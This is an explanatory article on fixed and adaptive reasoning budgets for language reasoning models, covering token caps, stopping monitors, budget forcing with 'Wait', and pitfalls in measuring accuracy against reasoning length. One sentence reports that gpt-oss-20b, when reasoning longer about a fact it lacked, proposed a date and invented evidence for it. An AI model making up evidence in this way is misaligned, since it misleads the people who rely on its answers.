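# Fixed and adaptive reasoning budgets: should a model decide how much to think?

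## What a reasoning budget limits, and who sets it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The reasoning uses tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. An easy question may take a few hundred of them and a hard one tens of thousands. Every token costs money and takes time, so someone has to set a reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning a question may get.

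A fixed budget, which some papers call a "static budget", sets the same limit for every question. An adaptive budget varies with the question, or with how the reasoning is going. The reason to adapt is that some questions need more reasoning than others, as a tax return does compared with 7 × 8. Adapting well is hard because whoever sets the budget has to guess which questions need more tokens without knowing the right answers.

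### From question to answer

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, write the process as x → z → y, where x is the question, z is the trace and y is the answer. The trace is the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. The model produces it one token at a time, each token depending on everything before it, until it produces a special end-of-thinking marker. Whatever follows the marker is the answer. Training rewards correct answers, often with an extra reward for keeping to the format. The reward, as Ghosal and colleagues write it, has no term for length, so it does not encourage brevity.

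The software treats the marker like any other token, so whoever runs the model can insert it early to end the reasoning or suppress it to prolong the reasoning. Most methods of controlling a trace's length from outside rely on these two operations.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) includes an example of the first move. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B was given a school problem in which Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and was asked how old Allen will be in ten years. The ratio makes 18 parts of nine years each, so Allen is 99 now and the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens before it ended its trace. Dong and colleagues then cut the trace after a chosen number of tokens, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final answer:", and let the model continue. The result is a provisional answer, which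 is the answer a model gives when its reasoning is interrupted.

| Reasoning tokens before the interruption | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early answer of 99 is Allen's age today, so the model may have solved the ratio without adding the ten years, though that is a guess from the number alone. At 256 and 384 tokens the answers are wrong in new ways. From 512 tokens on they are right, and the second half of the trace only confirms them. Full reasoning means letting the trace run until the model ends it or it reaches a very high cap. A question is lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and the stopped model does not, as happens here when the model stops at 256 tokens and returns 112.

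Reading one trace at several points is also a way to study budgets with little compute. *ThinkJev* (2026) explains that this is valid because, with the same random seed, a model writes the same first 512 tokens under a budget of 512 as under a budget of 4,096. One run therefore gives the answer under every smaller budget, at least for that trace. Another seed would produce a different trace, and the model might reach 109 earlier or later than it did here.

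OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens even though its customers cannot see them, and says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, according to *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, even when the response contains only a summary of it or no reasoning text. Response time depends on the number of tokens too, because a model writes them one after another. Dong and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, under several rules for ending the reasoning, and under each the mean time per token stayed within 2% of its value under full reasoning. For Allen's age, stopping the reasoning at 512 tokens would have brought the total to 517, including the short answer, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning.

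### What a budget can limit

In their survey *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) name three things that a budget can limit: tokens, steps and paths. A token limit is the most direct, since the operator pays by the token. A step limit counts stretches of reasoning, such as one line of a calculation or one attempt at a sub-problem. Steps vary in length, so a limit of ten steps does not fix the cost. The limit also depends on how someone divides the text into steps.

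A path is one complete attempt at a question, sampled separately from the others. A system that samples several paths usually takes the answer that most of them agree on. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the budget in paths and allows 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 per question. Eight attempts at Allen's age, each as long as the recorded one, would use about 8,500 tokens. The limits can also combine. For example, an operator with 16,000 tokens may use them all on one long trace or divide them among several shorter ones. Compute and length are best counted in tokens throughout, so that these budgets can be compared.

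### Who sets it

Three parties can set the budget. The operator can set a numerical limit before any question arrives. A monitor, a program that tracks the model's reasoning as it happens, can end the trace when some condition holds. Or the model can end its own reasoning by producing an end-of-thinking marker.

An outside limit needs no information about the question, but it does need a way to get an answer from an unfinished trace. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one method. When the trace reaches the user's threshold, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must now give its solution, followed by the end-of-thinking marker. Qwen3 was never trained to answer from half-finished reasoning, but gained this ability from training on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. Because the inserted sentence mentions time pressure,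 *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) also tests a cap that inserts only the marker, to separate the effect of the shorter trace from the effect of the wording.

Some outside limits are cruder and simply cut the text off. OpenAI, for example, lets customers limit the total tokens in a response, including reasoning. A response can reach that limit before the model has written any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

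A monitor needs a stopping rule, which determines when it ends the reasoning and has the model answer. Most such rules rely on an uncertainty signal, a number computed from the model's outputs or internal states and meant to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. One simple signal is agreement between successive provisional answers. In the question about Allen's age, suppose the monitor prompts the model for an answer at each of the seven points in the table and stops once two answers in a row agree. It stops at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99. If it requires three matching answers in a row, it stops with the right answer, 109, but only at 1,024 tokens. Counting the tokens spent on the seven provisional answers, that saves fewer than ten tokens over full reasoning. One question proves nothing about monitors in general, but all of them risk either stopping too soon or saving nothing.

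When the model sets its own budget, it does so using what it learned in training. Wu and colleagues also distinguish policies that a model learns from control that someone applies while it runs. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that a model may learn when to reason longer, how much computation to allocate and which tools to call. In commercial products, the parties usually share control of the budget. A customer picks an effort level, such as low or high, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance, and may add a strict token limit.

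The monitor and the self-set budget are both older than reasoning models. For a self-set budget, *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a unit that learned when a network should stop computing on each input. Training penalized the network for computing time, and a hard limit, usually 100 steps, served as a safeguard. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) used the monitor approach, attaching small classifiers to the early layers of image-recognition networks so that an image could exit as soon as one of them was confident. In a small network, 94% of handwritten digits left at the first exit. *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence* (2023) traces later work from Graves through the Universal Transformer (2018) and PonderNet (2021), which both let the amount of computation vary with the input.

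### A cap is different from an exact length

Most fixed budgets are caps, which affect only traces that would otherwise exceed them. The model ends its trace about Allen's age at 1,060 tokens, so a 512-token cap would cut it roughly in half and a 2,048-token cap would have no effect. Anthropic's older *extended thinking* documentation warns that Claude may not use its whole token budget, especially above 32,000 tokens.

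A model that ends its own trace under a cap already adapts in part. In the traces that Dong and colleagues recorded, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 932 tokens for grade-school word problems, 3,575 for harder mathematics problems and 4,943 for graduate-level science questions, all with the same settings and a high cap. Token use under a fixed cap can therefore vary a great deal, although Wu and colleagues are right that the cap itself is the same for every input, whatever its difficulty. Their complaint about wasted reasoning still partly holds, since 1,060 tokens is a lot for the question about Allen's age when about 512 would have been enough.

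A low enough cap shortens the slowest responses. On a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, a fixed cap cut the 90th percentile of response time for Qwen3-8B from 139 seconds to 48. A much higher cap may serve only to catch failures. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, sometimes never produced the marker that ends reasoning and continued until they ran out of room, so without a limit they scored close to zero on benchmarks. The report therefore used a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it describes as generous but arbitrary.

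Forcing every question to an exact length is different from setting a cap. Ghosal and colleagues suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to finish, until the trace reached exactly the target, which ranged from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy fell as the forced length grew. For Allen's age, an exact length of 4,096 tokens would force the model to write some 3,000 more tokens after it was ready to answer, and each "Wait" could lead it to abandon 109. This is evidence about pushing a model past its own stopping point, but it is little evidence of whether a high cap does harm. *Entertain, then Cancel* distinguishes exact lengths, caps, and natural thinking with no cap, and anyone reading a claim that "more thinking hurts" should check which of them the experiment used.

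### The trade-off as a formula

Let x be a question and b(x) the number of tokens that someone allots to it. Let Acc(x, b) be the chance that the model answers x correctly after b tokens of reasoning. The problem is then to choose the function b so as to maximise

E[ Acc(x, b(x)) − λ · b(x) ]

where E is the average over the questions that the system will face and λ is the price of a token, measured in accuracy. A fixed budget adds the restriction b(x) = B for every x, which leaves a single number to choose. An adaptive budget drops the restriction. Wu and colleagues state the objective in the same form, as performance minus λ times cost. The time penalty that Graves added to his training in 2016 was a price of this sort too, and he found that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to its value, with no obvious way to choose it.

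Zhai and colleagues start instead with an operator who wants the most accuracy within a limit on average spending. Because all the questions share this limit, tokens spent on one are unavailable for the others. They show that the limit can be replaced by a penalty λ on cost. For a given λ, the best budget for each question x is the b that maximises Acc(x, b) − λ · C(b), where C(b) is the cost, so each question's budget can be chosen separately. They also prove that raising λ never raises average spending, so an operator can adjust λ until spending hits the target. When λ is zero, every question gets the maximum budget.

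Nobody knows Acc(x, b) in advance. Zhai and colleagues estimated it by collecting 48 responses to every question in their test sets, which works for an experiment but can't save tokens in a live service. A live system has to predict what kind of question it has received, using information that takes little compute to obtain.

### A toy case

An invented example shows how much that prediction matters. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and each question uses exactly the tokens it is given. The model answers 90% of easy questions correctly with 500 tokens or more. It answers 10% of hard questions correctly with 500 tokens and 70% with 4,000.

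| Rule | Accuracy | Mean tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens for every question | 50% | 500 |
| 4,000 tokens for every question | 80% | 4,000 |
| Perfect sorting: 500 for easy, 4,000 for hard | 80% | 2,250 |
| Sorting with 20% of each kind wrong | 74% | 2,250 |
| Sorting by coin toss | 65% | 2,250 |

The value of continuing is the chance of a correct answer after more reasoning minus the chance if the model stops now. At 500 tokens, it is 60 percentage points for a hard question and zero for an easy one. With perfect sorting, only questions with a positive value get more tokens, so accuracy matches that of giving every question 4,000 tokens while using little more than half as many.

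If 20% of each kind are sorted wrongly, accuracy on the easy questions doesn't change. Accuracy on the hard ones drops to 58% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10), and the average over both halves is 74%. Token use stays at 2,250, because the extra tokens used on easy questions equal the tokens withheld from hard ones. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect sorting is at most the share of questions sorted wrongly times the worst loss on any single question. If token use counts for almost nothing in the loss, the bound here is 20% of 60 points, or 12. The actual loss is 6 points, because half of the mistakes are on easy questions.

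Whether the imperfect sorter is worth using depends on how much accuracy an operator would trade for fewer tokens. Compared with giving every question 4,000 tokens, it loses 6 points of accuracy and saves 1,750 tokens per question, or 3.4 points per 1,000 tokens. Compared with giving every question 500, it gains 24 points and uses 1,750 more tokens, or 13.7 points per 1,000. If 500 and 4,000 are the only lengths available, the sorter beats both fixed budgets only for an operator who values 1,000 tokens at between 3.4 and 13.7 points of accuracy. The range narrows as the sorter makes more mistakes, and disappears if it sorts no better than a coin toss.

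These figures assume that each trace is exactly as long as its budget. Suppose instead that 4,000 tokens is a cap, and that the model ends its own trace at 500 tokens whenever the question is easy. The fixed budget then reaches 80% at a mean of 2,250 tokens, the same as perfect sorting, so a better rule could not save any more tokens. If the model runs to the cap even on easy questions, perfect sorting would still save a mean of 1,750 tokens. The trace about Allen's age falls between these two cases, because the model stopped well short of any high cap but used about twice the tokens it needed.

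## Measure how accuracy changes with reasoning length

The toy case gave the model's accuracy at each reasoning length. With a real model, an operator has to measure it by taking a sample of questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face, and counting how many the model gets right at each of several lengths. Adaptive control can beat a fixed budget only if the questions differ in how much reasoning they need. If they all need about 500 tokens, a fixed budget of 500 does as well as any adaptive rule.

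### Check how many answers the cap cuts off

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and changed only the cap on response length in tokens. The model ran with its thinking mode off and wrote its working in the response.

| Cap (tokens) | 8 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
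| Correct | 0.08% | 2.27% | 4.85% | 51.55% | 92.04% | 93.18% |
| Responses cut off | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 59.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose by 93 points as the token cap increased, with no change to the model. The score at eight tokens clearly doesn't reflect the model's ability. The 51.55% score at 256 tokens looks plausible but is just as misleading, because the cap cut off 59.2% of responses. Some of those must already have contained the correct answer, since only 40.8% of responses finished. The others might have been right with more tokens. In a related test on 512 questions, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answers wrong.

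According to Verma, a score is poor evidence of ability when the length cap still cuts off a substantial share of responses. A plot of accuracy against reasoning length should therefore show that share too.

When Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy stayed at about 93%, but the mean response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. Because responses were barely longer, this plateau doesn't show how more reasoning would affect accuracy.

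With the thinking mode on, the same model scored 8.4% at a cap of 256 tokens. On average, it spent all 256 on reasoning and never began its answer, so the gap between this score and the 51.55% above doesn't show that thinking makes the model worse at arithmetic.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) also came close to a wrong conclusion because its token limit was too low. It tested whether thinking keeps a model from settling on a bad answer, such as advice to walk to the car wash, which leaves the car at home. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, thinking appeared to help, and the model settled on wrong answers in 45–95% of cases, depending on the condition. But 35 responses had not settled on any answer, and the limit had cut off 31 of them mid-thought. With 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85–100% and the improvement disappeared.

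For the same reason, a method that shortens reasoning can seem to make a model smarter. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, shortened the reasoning of some small models by making their internal memory fade faster. The smallest model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, mainly because more of its traces finished within the budget.

Asking the model for a provisional answer at each length avoids most of this trouble, because every question then gets an answer at every length. The resulting curve shows whether the model could already answer, not whether it had finished, which is what a plain cap measures.

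### Look at single questions as well as the average

Provisional answers also give a curve for each question, and most of these curves fit one of four patterns. The model solves the question with little or no reasoning, solves it late, never solves it, or reaches the right answer and then abandons it, which is the reverse of a lost question.

An average curve can hide the mix. Here are two invented sets of 100 questions:

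| | Solved at once | Solved late | Never solved | Solved, then abandoned | Accuracy, short budget | Accuracy, long budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60% | 70% |
| Set B | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 70% |

Sets A and B have identical averages. In set A, a perfect rule could reach 70% by giving the long budget to only ten questions, so its only benefit would be saving tokens. In set B, a perfect rule could reach 80%, because it would also stop early on the ten questions that the model gets wrong if it keeps reasoning.

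Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how models' answers change as their reasoning gets longer. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss, all open-weight models, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions from many subjects with up to ten options. They recorded a full reasoning trace for each question and cut it at every tenth of its length. At each cut, they made the model answer and recorded the probability of each option letter.

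Depending on the model, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the whole reasoning trace. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The content of the trace mattered much more than its length. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with the same number of random tokens, accuracy stayed within about four points of the score with no reasoning. With a trace about a different question, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 18.

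They then compared each question's first answer with its last. Most of the answers that changed went from wrong to right, but 7–11% on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro went from right to wrong. Ballon and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning sometimes leads models to wrong answers on harder questions.

Guessing could produce similar numbers. If a model guesses afresh each time on half of the questions, then with four options it starts right and ends wrong on 1/4 × 3/4 of that half, or about 9% of all questions. With ten options the figure is 4.5%. Both figures fall inside the measured ranges, so the totals don't show whether models abandoned right answers or made guesses that happened to change. The number of options may also explain as much of the gap between the benchmarks as difficulty does.

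Comparing only the first and last answers also misses changes between them, so a question that the model has right only at the halfway point counts as never solved. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) found that traces with the same end point can move between possible answers in very different ways. A tenth of a trace can also be 100 tokens for one question and 1,000 for another, so an operator choosing a token budget has to plot accuracy against tokens instead of against the fraction of the trace.

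A drop in accuracy late in a trace can come from formatting rather than from reasoning too long. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell sharply between 90% and 100% of the trace. This happened because in 27% of its traces the model wrote a command that puts a box around the final answer, which pushed the forced one-letter answer towards "A".

### Some questions need far more reasoning than others

How much extra reasoning improves accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including Google's Gemma 4 E4B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, with and without reasoning. On mathematics and science, full reasoning raised average accuracy by 31 to 50 points. On two benchmarks that test whether a model avoids false statements, it raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

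Similar-looking tasks can also differ in how much they gain from longer reasoning. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared low and high effort settings of OpenAI's o4-mini on tasks that depend on single characters. On ciphers, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 14% to 38% as tokens rose about sevenfold, from 3,404 to 24,118. On writing out a text as a log of keystrokes, it rose from 95% to 96% with three times the tokens. An operator serving both tasks could lower the effort on keystrokes and lose almost no accuracy. The operator would only need to know which task a request belongs to, which is much easier than judging the difficulty of each question.

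Some of the accuracy gains from reasoning come late in the trace. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), other models read part or all of a reasoning model's trace and then answered. Of the 3,455 cases that all of these readers got wrong from the question alone, one reader got 12.8% right after a tenth of the trace, 26.7% after half and 34.0% after all of it. Stopping at the halfway point would have been underthinking, or stopping too early, and would have given up about a fifth of the eventual gains.

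### How often a model abandons a right answer

Overthinking can mean reasoning that wastes tokens after the answer has settled, or reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They split each reasoning trace at its line breaks, forced an answer after every piece with a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer", and recorded the first piece after which the answer was correct. Most of their tests used models that reason about images, but they also ran two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on GPQA and on AIME 2025, a hard high-school mathematics competition.

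| | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Right at some point in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one, and it ranges from 20% to 33%. For the image questions, Caldarella and colleagues had another model sort 4,842 such traces by type of mistake. Most of the mistakes were errors of logic or misreadings of the picture, and few were errors of calculation. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase.

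Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found a much lower rate of right answers turning wrong. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 on competition mathematics problems and forced an answer every 512 tokens. Only 3.4% of 2,936 traces had a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens and a wrong one at the end.

The number of checks probably explains part of the difference. Caldarella and colleagues checked after every piece of a trace, and the average trace in their language-only tests had between 126 and 514 pieces. A passing guess that is correct at any of those points counts as a solved question. Zhou and colleagues checked each trace at most four times. In 240 traces, they counted 5 abandoned answers when checking every 512 tokens and 7 when checking every 256. The models and questions also differ, so it's hard to say how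 much of the gap comes from the checking.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against chance as the cause because the rate was higher for open-answer questions (24%) than for multiple-choice questions (11%), where a guess is more likely to be right. But in their language-only tests the open-answer traces were about three times as long, so a lucky answer had about three times as many chances to appear.

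A better test is to sample several new continuations from the same point in a trace. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the small model had the right answer, chosen without looking at how the trace ended, and sampled four new continuations from each. At 348 of the points, all four kept the right answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points whose original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

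When the model already had the right answer, continuing to reason lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points. It could not have raised accuracy, because all the answers were right at the start. In a live system, we don't know which answers are right, and when the current answer is wrong, continuing can't lower accuracy and may raise it.

Forced answers can also understate how well a model would do if it kept reasoning. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the earlier work contained an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false hint.

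Newer and larger models also rarely lose right answers on mathematics and lose them more often elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues took traces that had given a right answer at one point and measured how often answers drawn from later points were wrong. For gpt-oss-20b the rate was 0.8% on AIME 2026, 3.6% on competition mathematics and 13.3% on GPQA Diamond. They also drew eight answers at each of several random points in a trace. Accuracy fell by more than random sampling would explain, so some of the losses are real.

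### Why accuracy seems to fall in long traces

In 2025 several papers reported that longer reasoning could fail to help or even do harm, a pattern often called inverse scaling. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often solved easy puzzles early and then explored wrong solutions, while on moderately hard puzzles it found the right solution late. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b attempted more answers when it reasoned longer, and so made more things up. When asked for a fact that it did not have, the model proposed a date and then invented evidence for it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) reported that accuracy often follows an inverted U as reasoning gets longer.

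Some of the evidence for that shape comes from comparing long traces with short ones across different questions, and harder questions tend to produce longer traces. Ballon and colleagues also found that shorter traces were more accurate, but they warn that they could not control for difficulty. Comparing several answers to the same question does control for it. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer answers were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that drew both right and wrong answers. Even so, length may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems and found that the wrong ones contained more revisions and more bursts of revision that began late, as one would expect if those attempts were already failing.

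Accuracy curves can also fall because the set of traces being averaged changes. Many plots show accuracy among the traces still running at each length. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four traces, three of which have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. After two of the correct traces finish, only one of the remaining two is correct, so accuracy drops to 50% although no answer has changed.

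They split the change exactly. Let M(T) be the accuracy at length T of the traces still running at T. For a longer length T′,

M(T′) − M(T) = (change in accuracy from T to T′ among traces still running at T′) + (accuracy at T of traces still running at T′ − M(T))

The first term compares the same traces at two lengths, and the second measures the effect of other traces finishing. In the four-trace example, the first term is zero and the second is −25 points. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The first term was +8.5 points, because the traces that kept running improved, and the second was −16.8. For a 7-billion-parameter version, the terms were +20.0 and −24.4.

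The first term was positive in all eleven settings tested, although in a run with a cap of 16,384 tokens it was too uncertain to rule out zero. For Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model, even the uncorrected curve rose. These experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't settle what happens on questions of fact. A plot avoids the problem altogether if it includes every question at every length and, once a trace has finished, continues to use its final answer.

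This explanation doesn't cover the fall in accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues found at forced exact lengths, because no trace could finish early there.

### The hindsight oracle and its bias

After measuring the curves, the next step is to estimate how well a perfect rule for choosing budgets could do. The usual method is a hindsight oracle, which uses the correct answers to pick the shortest budget that gets each question right. For Allen's age it would pick 512 tokens. No live system can use the oracle, but it sets an upper limit for any rule that chooses among the same recorded answers.

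Nguyen and colleagues calculated it for twelve budgets between 512 and 32,768 tokens, as part of an audit of ten early-stopping methods. On mathematics and science, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4%. On the two factuality benchmarks, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-8B model distilled from R1 from 54.0% to 73.0%.

Those gains are too high, because the oracle gets several tries at each question and counts it as correct if any of them succeeds. If a model guessed at random, independently at each of the twelve budgets, the oracle would still score about 97% on four-option questions, since the chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − (3/4)^12.

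Real answers to the same question are correlated, so the inflation is smaller. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the oracle's accuracy over k separate attempts as the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over all questions, where q is the chance that one attempt at a given question succeeds. Suppose a model is right half of the time. If q is 0.5 for every question, four attempts raise the oracle's accuracy to 94%. If the model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, the oracle's accuracy stays at 50% however many attempts are made.

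On GPQA Diamond, complete attempts are much closer to the second case. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) sampled five answers per question from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, and all five chose the same letter in 87.5% of cases. Picking the best of the five in hindsight gained 3 points. Caldarella and colleagues' oracle gained 20 to 22 points on GPQA, but it used other models and answers forced from unfinished reasoning. Those answers are probably less settled, and the oracle had more than a hundred to choose from on a typical question. The possible gain is much smaller when answers are open-ended and there are few checks. Zhou and colleagues' oracle gained 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, while saving 39% of the tokens.

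An operator who mainly wants to save tokens can use a more cautious oracle, one that stops early only on questions the full run already gets right. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) uses this kind of oracle for a system that searches for documents before answering. Accuracy stays equal to the full run's, so only the token saving is left to measure. A lucky early answer can still make that saving look too large. Drawing a few fresh answers at the length the oracle picked would catch many of these cases, since a blind guess among four options is right again only a quarter of the time.

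We can also estimate the saving without knowing the correct answers, by finding where the provisional answer first matches the final one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) did this for five models and found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after that point, much as in the trace about Allen's age. The first match can happen by chance, and the model may change its answer several times before returning to it, so it is safer to find the point after which the answer never changes.

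## Set the same limit for every question

An operator doesn't have the correct answers that the hindsight oracle uses. The simplest alternative is to set one limit, B, for every question, counted in tokens, steps or paths.

### Capping the tokens

The crudest fixed budget is a hard cap, which can cut off a response before the answer begins. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, call this failure reasoning-trace overflow. They gave seven open-weight models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses used all 32,000 on reasoning and contained no program. Most models rarely overflowed on simple tasks, but one 7-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA did so on 27.7% of them.

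A higher cap would not have fixed most of these responses, because in 94% of them the model was stuck repeating the same text. Twist and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use.

The usual problem with a small cap is too little room. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reports tests of a reasoning model on long prompts full of background material. With 1,536 tokens for reasoning and answer together, 36–50% of the responses came back empty, depending on the condition. When the same questions got 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the share fell to 1.8–5.4%.

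Inserting an end-of-thinking marker when the trace reaches B tokens avoids most empty answers, because the model then writes its answer from a separate allowance. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a setting for this, which the *Mellum2 Technical Report* used for its 32,000-token limit. The right allowance depends on the task. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allowed 50 tokens for the answer to a mathematics problem, but writing a program may take thousands.

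Some models keep reasoning after the interruption. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried to stop four models early by adding a hint or an instruction to the end of the unfinished response, but this did not work reliably. Replacing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, worked for three of them. The fourth, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, kept reasoning.

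Reasoning models often stay nearly as accurate when a cap shortens their traces. Wu found that models with short solutions began to lose correct answers once the cap was about 100 tokens below what they needed, but a model with long traces could still answer correctly with a third of its original output. The trace about Allen's age is also longer than it needs to be.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, combined closing the trace with a way of lengthening it, and called the result budget forcing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then controlled the length of its reasoning as follows:

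1. If the trace reaches the maximum, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers.
2. If the model tries to finish before the minimum, the software suppresses the marker and may add the word "Wait", and the model continues.
3. Between the two limits, the model can stop when it likes.

Adding "Wait" raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The improvement flattened after about six additions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

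Wu tested the lengthening step on four other models, using the same 30 problems. In the table, "Unchanged" is the share of answers that stayed the same after the second "Wait".

| Model | First answer correct | After one "Wait" | After two | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
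| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

The largest gain was 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30. The s1 model's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. An operator who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model improved with two, four and six additions but got worse with eight, while the same base model, trained differently, got worse throughout. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, also found that budget forcing helps in some cases but not in others.

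Wu argues that most of the apparent benefit of budget forcing comes from the maximum. Accuracy rises with the cap because low caps force premature answers, and this happened in every model Wu managed to cut short, whether or not it had trained on long traces. So the rise is weak evidence that pushing a model past its natural stopping point would help. Ghosal and colleagues' exact-length experiments support this argument, since accuracy fell as the forced length grew.

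### Counting steps or paths instead

A step budget can be a fixed number of revision rounds, in which the model reviews its answer and tries again. Adding "Wait" exactly twice on every question gives the model two revision rounds.

A model can offset a step limit by writing longer steps. Muennighoff and colleagues told their model how many steps to take, with each step meant to be about 100 tokens. When they asked for fewer steps, it put more tokens into each one, and the total hardly changed.

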